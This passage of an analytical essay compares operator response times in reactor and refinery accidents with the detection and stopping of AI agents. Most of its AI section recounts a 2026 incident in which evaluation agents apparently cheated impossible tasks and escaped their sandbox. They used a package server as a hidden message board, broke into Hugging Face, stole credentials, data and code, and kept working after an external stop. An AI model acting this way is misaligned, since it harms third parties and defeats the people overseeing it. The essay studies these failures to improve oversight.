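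It also matters why the real crews were slow. If they couldn't tell what was wrong, a designer should allow for that delay. But some may have had no need to hurry. A crew that spent 20 minutes checking a slow leak because it had hours to deal with it might have acted in two minutes if necessary. Response times alone don't distinguish these cases, and both probably contribute to the factor of six or seven.

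The simulator timings suggest that crews often act well inside 30 minutes, at least when the alarm is clear and they have practised the response. The plant records and the harder emergencies support a longer window when crews have to find the fault first. The American standard was probably right to let the time depend on the event, but how clearly the plant indicates what is wrong seems a better guide than how rare the event is. Clarity is harder to use in design, because designers can look up an event's expected frequency but have to estimate how confusing it will be to a crew that hasn't seen it before.

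## What accident investigations show about the first minutes

The researchers who timed crews in simulators had no practical way to count wrong actions, but official inquiries into real accidents record them, often to the second. The inquiries into three reactor emergencies and three accidents at refineries and an oil depot are detailed enough to show what the automatic systems did, what people did early on, and whether a no-credit window would have changed the outcome.

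### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania began to stop. The reactor circuit heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor tripped automatically. Five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut.

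Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons (3.8 cubic metres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressuriser was rising, and he had been trained not to let it fill completely, because pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. He took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. But the pressure was still falling, which pointed to a leak. Soon steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing water up into the pressuriser and raising the level further.

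In the first 100 minutes, the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons through the stuck valve and a drain line that the operators had opened. That averages 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the emergency pumps had been supplying and more than three times what they supplied after the crew reduced the flow.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Over the rest of the first half hour, the crew didn't put together several clues: an alarm for water in the basement sump at 4:11, a burst disc on the drain tank at 4:15, and a high neutron count at 4:20. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was far hotter than the temperature that an emergency procedure gave as a sign of an open valve. The operators attributed the heat to the valve's earlier opening and to a slight leak there that they were used to. At 6:22, after 2 hours and 22 minutes, someone finally closed a backup valve, but the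 top of the core was already uncovered. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

A no-credit window would have added very little here, because the designers had already automated the action that mattered. ONR's rule against cancelling a correct safety action is more relevant. If the low-pressure signal had persisted, that rule would have kept both pumps running until about 4:30. The crew could then have cut them back for the same mistaken reason, since they went on misreading the plant for nearly two more hours. But half an hour of full injection would probably have prevented much of the boiling that made the instruments confusing, so the crew might have faced an easier problem.

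Neither rule would have corrected the misleading light or the training. Two valves on the emergency supply to the steam generators were also closed for the first eight minutes, and neither rule would have reopened them. The closed valves did no lasting harm, but they distracted the crew from the leak.

The original crew might never have found the leak, however much time they had. One account credits a supervisor arriving for the next shift with getting the backup valve closed, and another credits an engineer who asked about it on a conference call. Frederick testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

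### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

The operators at Fukushima Daiichi also stopped a cooling system that had started automatically, but they had a better reason. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which takes steam from the reactor, condenses it in pipes that run through a tank of water, and returns the condensed water to the reactor by gravity. It needs no pump, but an operator or an automatic system has to open its valves.

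The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and the reactor tripped. The condenser started automatically at 14:52. By 15:03, according to the IAEA, the drop in pressure showed that the condenser was cooling the reactor too fast, and operators closed valves on both of its trains. The plant's technical specifications limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the reactor vessel's steel from thermal stress. The operators then controlled the pressure by running one train intermittently. Neither train was running at 15:37, when the tsunami knocked out the plant's power.

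The crew lost most of their instruments and could no longer tell whether the condenser was working. Loss of battery power can also signal the condenser's isolation valves to close, a precaution against leaks from a broken pipe. Some power had returned by 18:18, and operators opened valves and saw steam, but it soon faded and they closed a valve again at 18:25. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, later found that the condenser's tank was still 65 per cent full; its normal level is 80 per cent. TEPCO concluded that the condenser could have kept cooling the reactor if the valve had stayed open.

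It is less certain that this would have saved the core. According to press reports that TEPCO (2011) responded to, an analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization found that restarting the condenser within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown. That hour ended at about 16:37, more than an hour and a half before the operators opened the valves. Yamamoto, Narabayashi and colleagues calculated in *Evaluation of the operating condition in Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1* that a properly working condenser could have removed the decay heat at 18:18, but their results also showed the core becoming uncovered. The Science Council of Japan (2017) still listed the condenser's operation among the key issues for Unit 1.

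A 30-minute window counted from the earthquake would have ended at 15:16, 21 minutes before the power failed. The reactor had no trouble during that half hour. The rule against cancelling a safety action might not have applied either, because the pressure had fallen well below the level that started the condenser, so the start signal had probably cleared. Even if the condenser had still been running at 15:37, it might have shut itself off when the batteries failed.

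If the clock starts at the tsunami instead, a 60-minute deadline would seem to leave time for an operator action after a 30-minute window. But under the IAEA's design requirements, a designer can rely on operators only if they have adequate instruments and controls, and this crew had lost most of theirs. The 72-hour standard for newer passive reactors wouldn't have kept seawater out of the electrical rooms, but it comes much closer to what Unit 1 needed, provided that the valves stay open when power fails.

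### Davis-Besse, 1985

Most no-credit rules allow operators to start a safety system early. An operator at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio tried to do this but disabled the system instead. He and his colleagues then restored it using means that no automatic controller had.

The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the event from computer records and interviews. Just after 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main pumps feeding the steam generators failed and the reactor tripped automatically. A false signal then apparently closed the main steam valves, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. The steam generators began to boil dry, and the plant needed its emergency feedwater system.

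| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:41:04 | The first of two automatic channels orders emergency feedwater to start |
| 01:41:08 | An operator, trying to start the system by hand, presses the wrong two buttons and cuts off both steam generators |
| 01:41:13 | The second channel reaches its own automatic starting point, but the operator's command takes priority |
| 01:41:31 to 01:41:44 | Both emergency pumps overspeed and trip |
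| 01:42:00 | The shift supervisor corrects the command, but two valves stay shut |
| 01:44 | Staff start leaving the control room to work on the equipment by hand |
| 01:49:28 | The second of the two valves is open |
| 01:51:30 | A separate startup pump begins delivering water |
| 01:53:22 and 01:54:46 | The two emergency pumps deliver significant flow |

The operator had learned to trip by hand any system that he expected to trip automatically, and he asked the supervisor's permission first. Doing so could have saved at most five seconds on one channel, because the other had already acted. The supervisor checked his decision to trip the system but not his choice of button. The operator had never started this system before, and the simulator he trained on didn't include it. The panel had two columns of five similar buttons near the floor. He pressed the top pair, which signaled a leak in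 both steam generators, and the system isolated both as designed.

According to the NRC, the operator's mistake would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had then worked properly. *Information Notice No. 85-50* lists the wrong buttons, the pump trips and the stuck valves as three separate problems, but they were probably connected. The valves had been open until the operator's command closed them. The command also made the pumps draw steam through long connecting pipes, where it had probably condensed into water. The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, suspected that this water made the pumps' turbines overspeed. The company had never tested the pumps in that arrangement. If the operator had waited five seconds, the automatic system might well have worked.

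From 1:44, people did all the useful work. Operators could no longer restore feedwater from the control room, so staff ran to locked rooms and opened the valves by hand. The two operators sent to reset the pumps couldn't get either one running until a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench on both. To make the startup pump available, the assistant shift supervisor opened four valves and fitted fuses at four places in the plant. He took about 4 minutes, although other operators had needed 15 to 20 when they walked through the same procedure. The plant had been without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes.

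The operators could also have cooled the core by pumping water directly into the reactor circuit and letting it escape through the relief valve. Plant procedure required this once both steam generators were dry, which they were by about 1:49. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the feedwater back at any moment and knew that this method would mean days of cleanup. He also couldn't easily tell that the generators were dry, because the gauges were hard to read and both displays that summarised such information were out of order. The operations superintendent knew of analyses indicating that the core would probably stay covered if this cooling began within half an hour. A 30-minute no-credit window would cover that whole period, so a designer couldn't have counted on the supervisor to start the cooling in time.

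The relief valve stuck open here too. An operator closed its backup valve after 24 seconds, partly as a precaution, without knowing that the relief valve had failed.

A strict no-credit design would have given Davis-Besse more dependable automatic feedwater. But turning the rule into a ban on early action would have prevented the recovery as well as the mistake. A design could instead have kept operators from isolating both steam generators at once. A rule about operator timing would not have led Toledo Edison to fix the buttons or valves sooner. NRC notes that the company had identified the buttons as a priority for correction in January 1985 but didn't expect to finish the change until late 1986. One of the valves had failed to reopen in March 1984, and the company had returned it to service without testing it against the pressure it would face in an accident.

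### Milford Haven, 1994

In the process plant accidents, the trouble built up over hours, so it is less obvious when the first half hour began.

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a thunderstorm on 24 July 1994 disturbed the whole site, and during the morning staff shut down every unit except one. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a summary by the Belgian government's chemical risks directorate, a low-level alarm in the remaining unit led to the closing of several valves. When the level recovered, one valve failed to reopen, although the control room display showed it as open. Liquid could not flow out and overfilled several vessels.

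The automation had protected the unit from the low level but then gave the operators false information about the valve. The operators spent hours trying to keep the unit running. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, they eventually realised something was wrong and tried to send the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system overloaded and a corroded pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. The release exploded, injuring 26 people.

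HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. That is roughly 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. The report also found that the control screens gave no proper overview of the process, and that staff should have shut the unit down instead of trying to keep it going.

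A 30-minute window starting at the storm, or even at the valve failure, would have ended long before the explosion. Applying the process industry's test to each hazard separately would have helped more. If an analyst had considered liquid overfilling the flare drum and assumed that operators would miss the alarm during an upset, they would have asked for an automatic system to stop the inflow or empty the drum. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, recommends a critical high-level alarm on such drums to start removing liquid promptly, and a limit on the total number of alarms. Neither measure would have repaired the corroded pipe. According to HSE, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed also contributed to the accident.

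### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tall distillation tower for more than three hours without drawing any out, contrary to the startup instructions. The tower overfilled, and liquid passed through the relief system to a drum that vented straight into the air. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

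None of the tower's level instruments was working properly that day. The tower also had no automatic device to cut off the feed when the level got too high. The relief valves did open, but they sent the liquid to a place where it could catch fire.

Of the six cases, this is the one in which a no-credit rule would most clearly have changed the design. A designer who couldn't count on operators to notice the level would have needed an automatic cut-off with its own sensor. ONR's half hour starts when the instruments show the operator that something is needed, so for these operators it might never have started. Although the alarms failed to alert them to the danger, as EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reported, BP fired several employees.

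But a cut-off only helps if the site keeps it working. The CSB found that the refinery should not have started the tower, because the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already faulty. The company could also have started it with a faulty cut-off. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* attributes the disaster to failings throughout the corporation.

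### Buncefield, 2005

The Buncefield depot, north of London, had the automatic cut-off that Texas City lacked. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, employees could follow the level on a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the filling automatically.

At Buncefield, the tank's gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) reported early findings that petrol kept flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour and that the tank was full by about 5:20. BTW Media puts the start of the overflow slightly later, at 5:37, and the first major explosion just after 6:01. At the original rate, about 220 cubic metres would have overflowed in those 24 minutes.

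The switch never acted because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. Human Factors 101 traces this to the supplier, which hadn't made clear to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site what the padlock was for. With the gauge stuck and the switch disabled, the control room had no alarm to respond to.

On paper the depot already followed the no-credit principle, because its last defence against an overflow was a switch that didn't depend on an operator. A rule crediting no operator action for 30 minutes would therefore have changed very little. Somebody needed to find out that the switch didn't work, by testing the whole function or asking the staff. According to IChemE, staff had no confidence in the switch, the site had run tanks for months without working switches, and people had stopped logging the regular faults.

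A person might also have caught the stuck gauge. Half an hour after it stuck, roughly 275 cubic metres had gone into the tank without changing the displayed level, and the tank didn't overflow for nearly two more hours. The gauge's software could raise an alarm if the measured change in level didn't match the expected change. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, reports that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 and that operators weren't using it as intended. With that alarm working, an operator would have had far more time to respond than any of the process industry's minimums require.

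### Misunderstandings that outlasted the half hour

Slow reactions explain little of what went wrong in these accidents. At Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, the harmful actions came within minutes and followed the operators' training. At Fukushima, the crew promptly stopped the condenser to comply with a written limit. These cases support the view that early actions can be dangerous, but they suggest that a rule against disabling safety systems would be more useful than a longer period in which the safety analysis credits no operator action.

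The cases fit less well with the idea that people become reliable once they have had time to think. The crew at Three Mile Island misread the plant for more than two hours, the operators at Texas City filled the tower for more than three hours, and those at Milford Haven struggled for several hours. The 1983 handbook's curve gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a crew will fail to diagnose one abnormal event within 60 minutes. A few accidents can't refute a probability that small, because rare failures are what we would expect to find among accidents. But the long delays all happened because instruments gave wrong or incomplete information about a valve or a level. Waiting doesn't correct a false reading, so a curve that depends mainly on time will be too optimistic for events of this kind.

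### What investigators rarely see

Accident files can't show how often early operator action does harm, because investigators rarely study the cases where it helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators act early 1,000 times, helping 990 times and making things worse 10 times. If investigators study all 10 bad outcomes but only 1 in 100 of the good ones, the files will hold about 10 of each. A reader would conclude that early action is harmful half the time, when the real figure is 1 per cent. Investigators also rarely study automatic trips that work, so the files can't show whether people or machines do better.

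Failures without serious consequences often go unexamined. Texas City had eight serious incidents involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, and the refinery investigated three. Davis-Besse is unusual because the NRC sent a team the next day although the plant had suffered no major damage. Investigators chose that case because the plant lost cooling, not because the event ended badly, so it may give the fairest picture of what crews do. The crew took one seriously harmful early action and several that rescued the plant.

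The same plant had a less well-known success eight years earlier. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island 18 months later. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. For about 20 minutes his crew responded almost exactly as the Three Mile Island crew would, and then he realised what was happening. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because his reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent power and produced much less decay heat. Still, the crews faced nearly the same symptoms, and a 30-minute window would have been long enough only for the Davis-Besse crew, which dealt with the leak in about 20 minutes, while the Three Mile Island crew took 142.

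## How fast AI agents have caused harm and how fast people noticed

When something breaks at a reactor or a refinery, an operator is usually in the control room, and at least some instruments react. An AI agent can do harm for days while nobody is watching. A timeline of an agent incident therefore has to separate four intervals: from the first harmful action to irreversible harm, from the first harmful action to detection, from detection to a human decision, and from that decision to an effective stop. ONR's no-credit window starts at the alarm, so it excludes the time detection takes.

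One incident left enough records to measure several of these intervals at least roughly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into production servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report that gives many times to the minute, and Hugging Face published its own timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

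The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They left much of the reading to AI agents because there was so much material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They didn't examine how OpenAI investigated and responded, so OpenAI's detection and stop times come from the company's own account.

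### An evaluation with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. Some began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages.

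Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions online.

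Customers' agents run under different conditions. OpenAI found afterwards that the models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents attack anything, but better evidence of how fast agents can move once they start and how long a capable company can take to notice.

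### An alert two weeks before the attack

OpenAI had a warning in June. At 20:15 on 26 June (all times here are UTC), agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

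The agents carried on until their traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident and took the server offline later that day.

So detection took about a day at most, while the compromise lasted nearly nine days. The staff seem to have decided fairly quickly to carry on. They had identified the right evaluation and server but underestimated what the activity meant, a bit like the crew at Three Mile Island. More time to think helps only if people keep investigating after their first answer.

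It's also unclear when OpenAI detected the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team had already observed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. One team's observation doesn't lead to a response unless it reaches someone who can stop the run and understands why that might be necessary. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

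OpenAI rebuilt the server, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The earliest agents in the records Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 that day. By 00:06 on 8 July, roughly three hours later, agents had reached the outside internet again.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Most of the times below come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found the sudden exit of agents on 12 July. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

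| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet from the test environment |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code on a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds working Hugging Face user credentials that were already public, and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server discloses internal information |
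| 11 July, 05:04 | Hugging Face's own credentials are on the agents' message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private 731 MB dataset reaches OpenAI's test environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy Hugging Face source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |

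The two companies' timelines don't fully agree. noze reports that agents were running commands on the third-party system from 04:01 on 9 July, four and a half hours before OpenAI's first confirmed case. Both companies reconstructed events from logs, so some intervals could be off by hours.

The first interval depends on what counts as irreversible. A company can cancel a stolen credential, as Hugging Face did, but it can't recall a copy of private data. The agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after the first disclosure. Wijk and colleagues describe many agents downloading private datasets that morning and participation in the attack rising rapidly at around 06:00, so irreversible harm probably followed within an hour or two. The source code took about 44 hours.

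The agents also did less harm than their access allowed. They ran code on 41 production servers and gained administrator-level control over parts of the system, but Hugging Face found that they had not altered its customer-facing models or datasets. According to noze, the confirmed access included five datasets containing solutions to two sets of cybersecurity challenges.

Nobody could have supervised this by approving each step. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, including 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. The message board averaged nearly 100 messages and files every ten minutes, almost ten times the threshold for an alarm flood in a process plant. A person who read only a few of those messages might have realised that something was wrong. But within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, so somebody who checked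 the logs once per shift would have found the collaboration well under way.

Hugging Face hasn't published the exact time it detected the attack, and the available sources suggest different dates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday 11 July.

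Both could be true, because the tools may have registered the attack on Saturday and people may not have recognised it until Monday. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but that nobody combined them and the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have contributed to the delay.

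Whether detection or response looks slow depends on which of these dates is used for detection. About 58 hours passed between the first disclosure and the last recorded action. If detection came on Monday, it took at least three-quarters of that time, and the response took at most 14 hours. If it came on Saturday, most of the delay was in the response.

### A stop that removed the leaders

Many of the agents ended suddenly at 01:30 on 12 July, a little over nine hours after the first command on a Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because so many ended together without having discussed running out of budget, but they don't know what the process was. The eleven agents that an AI model had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all ended by early that morning.

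The remaining agents continued the attack. On 12 July they carried out 3,892 of the actions Hugging Face recovered, about half the previous day's number. They then took production database credentials, joined Hugging Face's private network, and copied source code 23 hours after the exit. If someone at OpenAI had ordered the exit and then watched message board traffic fall, they might reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

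Hugging Face protected itself with its own stop on 13 July, but it didn't know who was running the agents and couldn't shut them down at the source. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait, apparently expecting the service to recover.

### Eight days to an alert at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the first disclosure at Hugging Face and nearly six days after the attack there had ended. The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, where agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator control of the package server and were moving into the surrounding infrastructure.

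OpenAI had heard about the Hugging Face attack by then. It dates its first contact to 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts that contact on 16 July, based on a conference talk by the company. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the two companies' first communication about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

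OpenAI and Willison both say OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack.

OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The published timeline doesn't show when somebody decided to stop them, so this figure combines the time taken to investigate, decide and start carrying out the decision. Meanwhile, at 14:43 the agents were reading through 956 stored secrets, by 15:59 they controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the challenge the evaluation had actually set.

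It's harder to say when the stop was complete. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym launches by 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of others derived from it. On 29 July, nearly ten days after the first runs stopped, it shut down one more version that staff had missed. There is no sign that this version was doing anything harmful, but a company can't be sure it has stopped a model until it knows everywhere the model is running.

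| Interval | Package server, from 26 June | Attack on Hugging Face, as Hugging Face saw it | Attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action to irreversible harm | Unknown | Probably 1 to 2 hours | Probably 1 to 2 hours |
| First harmful action to detection | About a day or less | Unknown, up to about 2 days | More than 8 days |
| Detection to decision | Soon, to carry on; 8 days, to stop | Unknown | Unknown |
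| Decision to effective stop | Probably hours | Unknown | Unknown; first runs stopped within 5 h 34 min of the alert |

### What an earlier alert would have changed

Detection at OpenAI took 97 per cent of the time between the first disclosure at Hugging Face and the first stopped run. If staff had acted the instant the alert arrived, OpenAI would have had somewhat less trouble, but Hugging Face would have been no better off.

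A rough calculation shows how much difference faster detection might have made. It combines three hypothetical earlier alert times with a response time of either the five and a half hours that responders took on 19 July or the 30 minutes that nuclear designers often assume.

| Alert at | Stop begins after 5 h 34 min | Stop begins after 30 min |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | 05:40, almost three days before Hugging Face's first loss | 00:36 on the same day |
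| First disclosure, 11 July, 04:38 | 10:12, after agents had shared credentials but before they ran commands | 05:08, four minutes after agents had shared credentials |
| First command, 11 July, 16:07 | 21:41, after agents had the keys to Hugging Face's code and private network | 16:37, before they had those keys |

Even the slower response would have been quick enough if the alert had come on 8 July. If it had come on 11 July, response speed would have mattered, and half an hour would have been slightly too long to keep the credentials off the message board. Slow response wasn't the main problem in July, but it could become the main problem at a company that detects incidents quickly. The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the runs as stopped as soon as responders start stopping them.

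OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be right, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI tested the claim on an attack it had already studied. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff got one and let the run continue.

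The long unattended runs gave the agents more opportunity to do damage. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across several experiments, and Wijk and colleagues report that many ran for days. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning it was allowed. A time limit on each run might have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed the problem, although the agents had learned to hand over their work. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more budget left.

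### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

One incident can't show how often people stop AI systems in time, but *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol that Perez, a law professor, had fixed in advance. He retained 1,213 incidents, and the analysis found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them (about 970).

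The analysis also identified what was missing in cases where it had been possible to stop the system but nobody did. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly something legal or institutional, such as the authority to order a stop. For physical harms and for agentic systems, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system.

Fixing the protocol in advance keeps a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the results, and using two models should catch many of the random errors that either makes alone. But both models could misread a vague report in the same way. A report that mentions no stop may also be incomplete, and people are less likely to report an incident that someone stopped before it did much damage. Both of these reporting problems would make the 80 per cent figure too high. It is harder still to decide whether someone could have stopped an incident,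 and what prevented them, because that depends on how the system was built and who controlled it.

The figure also measures something different from the intervals in the Hugging Face case, since a system that nobody stopped might have done its harm in a second or run for a year with everyone aware of it. If people do usually lack the technical capacity to stop an agent, faster detection alone won't help much. The Hugging Face case fits this only partly. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could apparently have stopped the run but didn't think it necessary. Perez distinguishes the means of stopping a system from the evidence that justifies stopping it, and the staff seem to have had the means without recognising the evidence.

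People can also fail to act when they can see a problem and have a way to stop it. Perez recounts an accident at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The danger was visible and anybody was allowed to press the button, so almost all of the delay came between detecting the danger and deciding to act. Such inaction is probably rare, since Perez also cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened nine times in ten. But the accident is a reason not to assume that people in that position will act.

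There is least evidence on how long it takes to stop a model after someone decides to stop it. One figure comes from a case in which the models were not known to have harmed anyone. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages by 1 July. A developer can apparently cut off a model that customers reach through its own service within hours, if it is willing to cut off every customer. In July, OpenAI's staff first had to find all the internal work that was using the model they wanted to stop.

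## Automatic stops now placed around AI agents

People were needed at nearly every step to stop the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. Someone at OpenAI had to read an alert, judge that it mattered, find the jobs running the model and shut them down. Since then, OpenAI has announced several arrangements that take over parts of this work, and government agencies have told other organisations to prepare emergency stops. The arrangements differ in how much they leave to a person and for how long.

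### Two half-hours in OpenAI's monitoring

Before July, OpenAI monitored some of its internal work, mainly staff use of its newest models and its most advanced training runs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, this monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI then extended it to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing at the time, the monitoring covers all use with tools.

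The monitoring works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or piece of a word, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

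OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the cost falls on internal research and not on customers. It also reports that the company didn't say how much of its computing it monitors, so the effect on OpenAI's total computing bill is unknown.

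Press accounts disagree about how fast a stop follows, probably because OpenAI's post contains two 30-minute periods. First, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. Second, if the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

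eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the second period correctly but says that the flagged process is then "immediately halted", which sounds automatic. The Next Web runs the two periods together into a single window. In OpenAI's post they come one after the other, and people do the pausing.

OpenAI's letter to two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, fits this reading. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) says that engineers were still developing those capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) adds that for now the process "runs through people", with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal. (The Next Web dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar (2026),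 in his reply of that day, dates it to 31 August.)

Under the August scheme, a flagged agent can keep running while people decide what to do. In nuclear plants, equipment acts first, and designers must assume that people need at least half an hour. OpenAI's half hour is instead the most time people may take, and staff can pause the agent sooner.

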